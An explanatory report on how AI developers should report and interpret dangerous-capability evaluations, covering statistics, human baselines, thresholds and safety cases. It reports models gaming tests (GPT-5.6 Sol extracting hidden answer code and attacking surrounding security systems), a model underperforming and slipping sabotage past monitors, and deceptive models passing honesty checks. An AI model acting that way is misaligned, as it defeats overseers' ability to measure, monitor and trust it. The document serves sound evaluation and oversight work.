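Suppose Model K's developer fully describes the scope of its test but reports only a score of 15 percent. Readers still can't tell whether that is an average or the best of many attempts, how much it might change if the developer reran the test, what a person would score, or whether better tools would have doubled it. STREAM's criteria on model performance and baseline performance include reporting these facts. Leaving out any of them can make a model look much safer or much more dangerous than it is.

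### Averages and best attempts

McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative figures in most cases. The mean shows how the model typically performs, and the maximum matters because an attacker may need only one dangerous answer. In their sample wording, an invented model, Apex, averages 47.3 percent on a test but scores 68.8 percent in its best run. In their sample human baseline, experts average 62 percent. If both samples described the same test, Apex would rank below the experts if the developer published only the mean, and above them if it published only the best run.

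The best score also tends to rise with the number of runs. Apex's scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8.2 points. If they follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs would average about 60 percent and the best of 100 about 68 percent, with no change in the model. A developer that publishes a best score therefore needs to say how many runs it came from, and should look at why that run scored highest. Luck may not fully explain Apex's best run, which used a more academic-sounding prompt that an attacker could copy.

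### How much ten attempts can show

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack a simulated company network by themselves. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that an early checkpoint (a saved version of the model) completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

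Ten attempts are a small sample of what the model would do in thousands. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true success rates, using a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. Wilson's formula is a common choice for small samples. If *p* is the share of *n* attempts that succeeded and *z* is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

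Applied to AISI's counts, it gives:

| Model | Completed attacks | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap substantially, so these counts are weak evidence that the later one was better. If both had a true success rate of 45 percent, a gap of three or more successes would appear about a quarter of the time.

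AISI had other evidence of improvement. The later checkpoint completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the early checkpoint had never completed it. AISI did not report in its first post how many attempts the early checkpoint made, which matters because ten failures would be much stronger evidence of improvement than two.

A report that compares two scores should give the interval for the difference, because the scores' own intervals can overlap even when the difference is unlikely to be chance. Apex averaged 47.3 percent, with an interval of 42.1 to 52.5, and the experts averaged 62 percent, with an interval of 51.7 to 72.3. These intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 26 points, so the experts are probably better.

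The choice of checkpoint can affect a public argument. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the evidence on Mythos in 2026 and noted that sceptics had pointed to GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of cyber benchmarks. On "The Last Ones", GPT-5.5 matched the early checkpoint but succeeded half as often as the later one. A chart labelled only "Mythos Preview" could therefore support either the sceptics or their opponents, depending on which checkpoint it showed, and ten attempts are too few to settle the matter.

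For long tasks, partial progress is often more informative than the number of complete successes. The early checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. Opus 4.6 never finished, so counting only completed attacks would have given it the same score as a model that failed at the first step.

Charts need labels for their error bars as well. AISI clearly labels the shaded bands on its chart of this simulation as the range from the worst attempt to the best. A reader who mistook them for confidence intervals would draw the wrong conclusion, because this range tends to widen as testers add attempts, while a confidence interval narrows. The number of attempts can also change within one chart. AISI ran some models 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million, so the right-hand side of those lines is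 less certain.

### When the model never succeeds

The strength of a result such as "the model did not succeed in any of our runs" depends on the number of runs. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 14 percent. By the usual 95 percent standard, 20 failures are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 percent.

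| Runs without a success | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Suppose that each attempt to attack Model K has a 5 percent chance of success. Testers who make 20 attempts will see no successes 36 percent of the time. An attacker who makes 50 attempts will succeed at least once 92 percent of the time.

These figures assume that the runs are independent. If a broken tool caused every failure, 300 runs would be no more reassuring than one, so testers should also read some of the failed attempts.

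The simplest formula for error bars relies on the central limit theorem, a result about averages of large samples, so it is unreliable for small tests. When every attempt fails, it gives a margin of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such error bars are usually far too narrow on small, specialised tests. They recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, which include many tests of dangerous capabilities.

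### The number of questions

A score also depends on which questions the developer happened to ask. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured score and the true one) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score. A score of 60% therefore has a margin of error of about 17 points on a 33-question test and less than 6 points on a 300-question test.

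Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error next to every score. Developers should label the standard error as such, because "± 3" could mean one standard error or a 95% interval, which is about twice as wide.

The standard error comes out too small if related questions are treated as independent. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems translated into several languages. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. In Miller's data, the standard error on MGSM was 0.86 points when he treated every question as independent and 1.62 when he grouped the translations of each problem. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

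Model K's ten attempts at each of 40 networks raise the same problem. The 400 attempts may not be independent, because the model may always get into the easy networks and never into the hard ones. If they were independent, its average of 6 networks would have a margin of error of about 1.4. If the model broke into the same six networks every time, the repeats would add no information and the margin would be about 4.4. The developer's published interval, 4 to 8, has a margin of 2, which is between these extremes, so the report should explain how the developer calculated it.

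Repeated attempts at each question still help, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, four answers to each question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Any further reduction requires more questions.

When two models answer the same questions, the developer can compare them one question at a time. Models tend to find the same questions hard, and this method removes much of the variation that comes from difficulty. The standard error of the difference is:

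√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × *r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

Suppose Model K scores 7 points higher than its predecessor, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. The margin of error on the difference depends on *r*, the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. If *r* is 0, the 95% margin is 8.3 points, so the gap could easily be chance. If *r* is 0.5, the margin is 5.9 points and the gap is probably real. Readers can't work out *r* from the two published scores, so the developer should publish it, or publish the difference with its confidence interval.

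Rankings of many models need more caution, since some gaps will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models. It found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant once it corrected for the number of comparisons.

### Results under other conditions

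Confidence intervals cover chance, but a score can also change because the testers made different choices. *Evaluation Cards* asks how uncertainty about the set-up could affect scores and rankings. STREAM asks developers to publish results under important variations, such as different safeguards or tools, or to state that they didn't test any. This also makes it harder to publish only the most flattering condition. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample table for Apex, which in shortened form is:

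| Condition | Mean (95% interval) | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% (42.1 to 52.5) | 68.8% |
| Better scaffolding | 52.6% (47.9 to 57.3) | 71.2% |
| Better scaffolding, higher resource limits, best of five answers | 63.7% (58.9 to 68.5) | 81.9% |

The improvement from scaffolding alone could be chance. The improvement in the last row is too large to be chance, but that row also adds extra resources and a choice among five answers, so a reader can't tell which of the two made the difference. Another row with only one of those additions would have separated their effects.

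A single sentence can include the most important conditions. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, in AISI's own set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, if the tasks resemble those in its test suite. The 16 minutes is the model's time horizon, the length of task that it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR also estimates time horizons. AISI says that results under its token limit understate what the newest models can do. It keeps the limit to compare models over time, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon.

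METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can matter. METR looks for the length of software task that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

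| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three ways of handling cheating have faults. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The choice would be even harder in a cyberattack test, because exploiting a flaw in the test environment takes some of the skills the test is meant to detect.

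The rule also affects the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. If METR had counted cheating as success, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been far ahead of Opus 4.6.

METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. A report with only the first row would have followed METR's normal method and included a confidence interval, but the third estimate is almost seven times the upper bound of that interval.

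### What people score on the same test

Google DeepMind's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro charted the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests alongside those of earlier Gemini models. The new model did somewhat better on every test, but the chart didn't show whether it knew as much as a specialist.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* redraws Google's chart of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results and adds scores from human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three. The expert scores came from published papers on the benchmarks, so Google could have included them without testing anyone.

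The reviewers also note that their chart compares scores from two different forms of the virology test. The experts took the harder form, which required every correct answer, and the model took the easier one, so the chart may exaggerate the model's advantage. The comparison is still useful because the reviewers disclosed the problem, but that test alone is not enough to conclude that the model outperforms virologists.

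Google's report gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human baseline, while OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 did the reverse. A reader needs both to tell whether a model's lead over the experts is larger than chance would produce.

A human average also depends on who took the test and how hard they tried. STREAM asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, their scores with uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the model's. It also asks how much time participants had, what resources they could use and what motivated them. The sample wording describes 15 people with PhDs who get eight hours, internet access without AI tools, and $200 an hour, with bonuses for high scores. It also says that 13 of the 15 worked in the US and that microbiologists did better on questions in their own field.

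These details matter because badly paid or rushed experts will score too low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Both a developer advertising its model's ability and a campaigner seeking to restrict the model could be tempted to use such a baseline.

Even careful testers often have incomplete human baselines. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for its six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. AISI discloses this in its post, so readers know where the figures are weakest.

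Some tests can't have a human baseline, for example because it would be illegal or dangerous for people to do the task. In those cases, STREAM asks developers to explain why there is no baseline and to give another point of comparison. A developer could ask a panel of biosecurity experts which scores would worry them, preferably before they see the model's result. A developer whose model is well behind the best ones can compare it with a more capable model.

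Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large total change. If five successive models each gain 4 points, the developer can truthfully describe every one as similar to the last, even though the fifth scores 20 points higher than the model before the first. McCaslin and colleagues call this a "ratcheting" effect. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as a human score, makes the total change visible.

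### "No significant difference" and "no uplift"

Human uplift studies have a built-in baseline, but their results are still easy to misreport. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

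The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models, but nobody taught them laboratory methods. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether participants completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent).

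The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial doesn't support the statement that "AI gave novices no uplift". The AI group succeeded 0.79 times as often as the other group, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with AI models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19 percent without AI models and 40 percent with them. They calculated that, at the low rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

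They therefore also analysed all five laboratory tasks in the trial together, which used much more of the data. They estimated that AI assistance made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability of some benefit. (The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence.) Other results also suggest a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

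These results are tentative. The researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and its interval includes the possibility that the models had no effect or even hindered participants. The gap in cell growing narrowly missed the usual standard for significance and was one of several comparisons. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Overall, models from mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, and an average effect larger than about 2.6 times is unlikely. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

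A developer that claims "no uplift" should first say how much uplift would matter, then show that the interval around its estimate excludes that much. If a 1.5-fold increase in success would be serious and success rates are near 6.6 percent, a trial would need roughly 1,300 participants to exclude that increase, even if both groups did equally well. Few developers will pay for a trial that large. Measuring progress through the steps, as Hong and colleagues did, takes less money and gets more information from a small trial.

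A report that says a model "gives novices uplift" should also name the task, because results can depend on the type of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for the odds of a correct answer. The percentage of correct answers rose by a factor of about 3.5. The two studies don't contradict each other, because this one tested answers and the other tested laboratory work.

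### Phrases that look like results

Some common phrases sound like findings but give readers nothing they can check. "Performed within expectations" is meaningless unless the developer says what it expected and when it wrote that down. The figures in these replacements are invented:

| Phrase | Replacement |
|---|---|
| "Model K performed within expectations." | "Before the test, we predicted that Model K would break into 5 to 9 of the 40 networks per attempt. It averaged 6 (95% confidence interval: 4 to 8)." |
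| "Model K scored above human average." | "Model K answered 48% of the 300 questions correctly (95% confidence interval: 42% to 54%). Twelve professional security testers averaged 31% (22% to 40%) on the same questions, with eight hours and internet access." |
| "Model K scored up to 60%." | "Model K averaged 41% over ten runs (95% confidence interval: 35% to 47%), and its best run scored 60%." |
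| "Model K was unable to complete the attack." | "Model K failed in all 20 attempts, so its true success rate could be as high as about 14%." |
| "Model K is similar to our previous model." | "Model K scored 4 points higher than our previous model on the same questions (95% confidence interval for the difference: −1 to 9) and 15 points higher than our model from two years ago." |
| "We found no significant uplift." | "Novices with Model K succeeded 0.8 times as often as those without it (95% confidence interval: 0.2 to 2.6), so our trial could not rule out a large uplift." |
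| "Model K has improved resistance to attacks." | "Testers got past Model K's safeguards in 12 of 200 attempts, compared with 31 of 200 for our previous model, using the same methods." |

A developer that didn't measure one of these figures can say so. "We have no human baseline for this test" is more useful to a reader than a claim of "above human average" that doesn't describe the people tested.

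## Connecting the results to a risk conclusion and a release decision

Model K broke into an average of 6 of 40 networks, and professional security testers averaged 22. To conclude from these scores that the model is safe to release, the developer also has to say how much ability would be dangerous, how well the test detects it, and how far the safeguards reduce the harm. Under the last group of STREAM criteria, on results interpretation, developers should write this reasoning down. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer do so once for a whole set of tests, since a conclusion about risk usually draws on several.

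### What a score can rule in or out

Some tests are good at ruling a danger out and others at ruling it in. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Nearly all the dangerous ones would pass an easy quiz on network security, but so would many safe ones. Few models of either kind would break into a well-defended network without help.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a fail |
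|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 98% | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| Hard task | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |

Failing the quiz almost rules the danger out, and passing the hard task nearly confirms it. Passing the quiz or failing the hard task changes the original 20 percent estimate much less. A developer that writes "the model failed our hardest test, so it is safe" is therefore using the wrong test for its conclusion. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and developers lose their best way to rule a danger out.

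### Fixing the rule before the test

STREAM asks the developer to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered this beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. In the sample wording, an invented developer gave its rule to the British and American government testing institutes before it ran the tests. It would move its model to a higher risk tier if at least three of these were true:

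- the model beat the average human expert on two or more benchmarks;
- it raised novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points;
- red-teamers got past its safeguards in at least 40 percent of attempts;
- it caused a "major" increase in the threat in four or more internal scenarios;
- more than half of an expert panel thought it needed stronger safeguards.

Setting the rule in advance is much better than deciding after the scores arrive, but this one has two gaps that readers should look for in any such rule. The first condition doesn't specify which score counts, so a model such as Apex could fall below the expert average in the standard set-up but above it with extra resources. The rule also doesn't account for how far a model exceeds each condition. A model that raised novices' success rate by 70 points, and whose safeguards red-teamers bypassed 95 percent of the time, could stay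 in the lower tier because it met only those two conditions.

McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to change its interpretation later, because new facts may emerge, as long as it acknowledges the change. The same should apply to the wording of a threshold. If a developer raises a threshold and its next model falls below the new one, readers can't tell whether the model would have reached the old one, so the report should give the verdict under both.

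### Forecasts, reviewers and disagreements

Suppose Model K's developer had set its threshold at an average of 8 networks. The model's average of 6 is below that, but its confidence interval extends to 8. Users also tend to find ways to get more out of a model after release, so STREAM asks for a prediction covering the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if anyone can download the model. The sample developer expects users to improve performance by a factor of about 1.3 within three or four months. The same improvement would take Model K to 7.8 networks, so a developer that wrote only "below our threshold" would leave out the most important point, which is that the model could nearly reach the threshold within months.

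Reviewers need time to work this out. Reading the records of Model K's 400 attempts would take 100 hours at 15 minutes each, and two people with two working days could read about a third of them. Under STREAM, a report should state how long the safety team had between the results and the release. In the sample, the team finished testing by 23 December, spent two weeks in January discussing the results, and released the model on 25 January. McCaslin and colleagues cite past releases where safety staff had only hours or days.

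The developer should also say how much weight it gave each piece of evidence. The sample ranks a study of novices as primary evidence, red-teaming and an internal test of 12 threat scenarios as important, and two benchmarks as less important. The developer can't describe the internal test in detail. That may be unavoidable, but readers should notice how much of a conclusion depends on evidence that outsiders can't examine.

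Disclosing disagreement inside the company is useful for the same reason. In the sample, three of eight core members of the safety team objected to the "medium" risk rating. One found the observations from the novice study more worrying than its numbers, another wanted four to six more weeks of red-teaming, and the third thought the forecast was too optimistic. An outside panel backed the rating two to one, and the company kept it but agreed to test again sooner. Readers can judge each objection themselves, which they could not do if the developer had written only that "the team reviewed the results". If nobody disagreed, under STREAM the developer should say so and explain how it would have handled a dispute.

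### Would a report on a dangerous model look the same?

A developer could disclose all of this without showing that its model is safe. A critic of Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 asked whether a company that had mistakenly released a deceptive model would have published much the same document.

Any reader can turn that question into a check. Imagine that the developer's conclusion is false, then take the evidence one item at a time and ask how likely the developer would have been to get the same result anyway. Set aside the items that would probably look the same, and see whether the rest still supports the conclusion. For a claim that Model K doesn't deceive people, the check might go like this:

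| Reported evidence | Would a deceptive model have produced it? |
|---|---|
| Model K never mentioned deceiving anyone in its written reasoning. | Quite possibly, if it can control what it writes. |
| It passed 50 honesty tests that the developer also used to guide training. | Very likely, because the developer would have kept changing it until it passed. |
| It passed 50 realistic honesty tests that the developer kept out of training. | Less likely, unless it recognised them as tests. |
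| Earlier versions, which were worse at hiding things, showed no deception either. | Less likely, because they would probably have slipped up. |
| It failed at sabotage even after the developer trained it on similar tasks. | Much less likely if it has the ability, because the training should have brought it out. |

The second row describes a common problem. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of deceptive models. If a developer runs it once, a pass is good evidence of honesty. But if the developer retrains the model after each failure and releases the first version that passes, every released model will have passed, so a pass is reassuring only if the retraining removed the deception and not just the signs of it. The evidence in the last row is about ability, not honesty, and a developer whose case depends on the model being too weak to do serious harm should say so plainly.

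The check also applies to a real result. OpenAI built traps from the hardest tasks in a hacking test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result could come from a well-behaved model or from one that recognised the traps. It is still some evidence of good behaviour, because the traps worked on Astra's predecessor and Astra solved some of the tasks honestly.

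### Three conclusions from 2026

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

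OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It cited expert assessments and tests from the preceding few days, and gave no scores. This was thin evidence, but "cannot rule out" needs much less support than "has reached" or "has not reached", since the developer only has to show that it lacks good evidence of safety. Because it could not rule out this level, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

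On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and this time it described the evidence. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the answers were in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

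These results closely match the wording of the first condition, with two gaps. The condition requires "many" systems, but OpenAI did not say how many would be enough. It also requires the model to work without human intervention, but OpenAI did not explain how much the experts helped. Neither gap matters much here, because a mistake would have made the company too cautious.

The second half of OpenAI's conclusion, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", is harder to support. In tests designed to get past refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have about an 83 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the other safeguards, which are filters, account monitoring and restricted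 access. OpenAI described these in its announcement, but did not say what result would have stopped the release.

In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, but judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for new ones. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Its automated tests for CB-2 covered designing RNA sequences and predicting which protein shells for a virus would package properly. These tasks are relevant to making a new weapon but are only small parts of the work, so Anthropic still had to use its judgment.

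Anthropic said that the judgment was close, so readers know that a slightly better model, or slightly better testing, could reverse it. A bare "below CB-2" would have hidden this. The release also depended less on the judgment than it might have, because only a small number of trusted partners got the model without Fable's extra safeguards. When a judgment is this close, a developer should also say what it would have done differently if the judgment had gone the other way.

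Anthropic uses words rather than thresholds to rate alignment risk, the risk that a model causes serious harm by acting against its developer's intentions. The executive summary of the Mythos 5 card at first called this risk "low". Sixteen days after publication, Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the section with the full analysis. Few readers could have spotted the mistake from the evidence, because there is no obvious boundary between the two phrases, and "very low" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million.

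In July, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5's alignment risk by comparing it with Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated as very low. It found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. This is a reasonable way to save work, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi quotes the resulting rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". With only "very low", readers would have seen the same label as before and missed the increase.

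### Safety cases, risk reports and published evidence

People who want better conclusions disagree about what kind of document would produce them. Supporters of safety cases want the developer to argue for safety, step by step, so that critics can see which step is weak. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, recommend this for models that a company uses internally. They divide the argument into three parts:

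- means: whether the model is able to cause the harm without anyone noticing;
- motive: whether it is inclined to;
- opportunity: whether its access, and the company's monitoring, would let it.

Delaney and colleagues apply the same three questions to employees who might misuse the model. Serious harm requires a yes to all three, so a developer with good arguments against each has some protection if one argument turns out to be wrong. If each argument had a 10 percent chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, all three would fail together once in a thousand cases. But a model that deceives its testers could hide both its abilities and its intentions, so the first two arguments could easily fail together. If they always did, the chance of all three failing would be one in a hundred. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm to weaken first,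 as models improve.

Their standard is also relative. The developer only has to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. That is practical, but the standard becomes easier to meet if the public systems become more dangerous.

*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that asking for a safety case makes researchers worse at finding danger, because their job becomes arguing that the model is safe. Redwood expects companies to face pressure to make the case look good, and to carry on even if they can't make a good one. It would prefer a risk report that covers incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and areas where there is too little evidence to rule out a risk. The report wouldn't need to state a level of risk.

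The main objection to risk reports concerns the burden of proof. Companies can avoid looking for evidence of danger, so it may be scarce even when the danger is real. With a safety case, scarce evidence means the company can't show that its system is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop, while with a risk report it means nobody has shown that the system is dangerous, which sounds like permission to go ahead. Redwood Research agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but doubts that a missing or poor safety case would be enough to make anyone act. It suggests that developers announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and that a risk report could include a safety case along with criticism of it.

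Calling a document a risk report rather than a safety case makes little difference. Anthropic opens its 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 with the conclusion it sets out to defend, that the risk of the model sabotaging work in ways that lead to later catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". Such a report is likely to have some of the weaknesses of a safety case.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that it is premature to send in auditors to verify companies' claims about the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. In her view, these claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and nobody has a settled way to measure the risk. She wants companies and outside investigators to first publish far more concrete evidence, in enough detail for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.

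Cotra gives three reasons for openness. Rival companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, and need enough detail to try a method themselves. Outside scientists could help set standards, and they have less to gain than company employees from moving quickly. Publication also lets people check the evaluators' work, since an investigator who publishes only a verdict could be careless or too friendly to the company without anyone noticing. She accepts that full openness is impossible, and notes that METR's report on the Hugging Face incident left out its prompts.

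Her argument is strongest for the risk she is writing about, but claims about dangerous capabilities are often precise enough to check now. For example, an auditor could confirm that Model K averaged 6 networks out of 40. Evidence alone also doesn't make a decision accountable. A developer that published every test record but no conclusion could release the model without telling the public why, and most customers and legislators could not work through the records themselves. Developers should publish both the evidence and the reasoning so that outsiders can accept one even if they reject the other.

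### Making the case against the conclusion

The writer of a safety report has an interest in its conclusion. Delaney and colleagues propose that reports present the strongest counterarguments to their own safety conclusions, and point out that engineers in nuclear power and aviation commonly challenge their own safety arguments in this way. They also ask developers to explain omissions, because readers otherwise can't tell whether an omission was deliberate. METR, for example, explained that it skipped some sabotage tests of GPT-5 because the model was too weak at long independent tasks for the tests to be necessary.

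OpenAI came close to this when it released Astra. Most of the seven main points in its *Safety overview* (2026) are reasons for confidence, but the fifth is that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra could underperform without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI added that it had told the model to evade the monitors in most of these tests, and that Astra was otherwise less likely to break restrictions. Readers therefore get the bad news together with its limits and the company's response. OpenAI could have gone further by saying what level of evasion would make it stop relying on the monitors.

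A developer could undermine this proposal by choosing a counterargument that is easy to rebut. Outsiders often supply better ones. For example, Anthropic counted the protein design trial, in which one run of Opus 5 sat idle for eight hours, as evidence that the model was weaker in biology than Mythos 5. thezvi replied that any sensible user would have intervened, so the failure is weak evidence about what a person could achieve with the model's help. Anthropic could have raised this objection itself and answered it with a run in which a person could intervene. To get strong counterarguments, a developer could ask the staff who disagreed with the decision to write them.

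A conclusion for Model K that meets most of these requests need not be long:

> We conclude that Model K, with its safeguards, would add little to what criminals without hacking skills can already do. In February, before testing, we told an outside institute that we would change our view if the model averaged 8 or more networks. It averaged 6, but the margin of error reaches 8, and we expect users to get close to 8 within four months. We have therefore applied the safeguards we would require above the threshold. Testers got past them in 12 of 200 attempts, and we would have stopped the release at 30. The strongest argument against our decision is that we allowed only eight hours per attempt, while criminals could let the model run for weeks. Two of our nine reviewers wanted a longer test before release. We will run one by June and restrict access if the average reaches 12. The reviewers had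 all the results for 15 days before release.

### Reports that arrive after the release

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a report and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, explaining that it didn't consider the model to be at the frontier.

A late report is still useful. Customers can stop using the model or add protections, researchers can find mistakes, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the filters or withdraw it. But a late report can't help the people who relied on the model in the meantime, and it does much less good for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take the copies back. The developer may also be less candid, because it has more to lose by admitting that the tests went badly once it has announced a product and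 signed up customers.

By late 2026, the leading developers usually published a long card with the model, and sometimes gave notice earlier. OpenAI first warned about Astra's cyber capabilities 27 days before releasing the model on 3 September. It summarised its main evidence two days before the release and published the full card on release day. This gave companies that defend networks almost four weeks to prepare, but readers of the card had no time to challenge the detailed evidence before the model was out.

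Developers also publish further results and analysis after releasing a system card. OpenAI (2026) updated some of Astra's alignment tests and added the new results to the card on 22 September. Anthropic published its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February, at least four days after the system card. The ratings in a card may therefore rest on analysis that readers can't see until later.

Even a report published on release day may be late, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Anthropic ran an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers send regulators an updated argument within 14 days of a change that undermines the old one, and a report every three months in any case. Some laws also set deadlines. Two weeks before a release,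 a developer could give the public the few results that matter most to its decision, while it can still change that decision if someone finds a mistake.

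## Withholding sensitive details and having them checked independently

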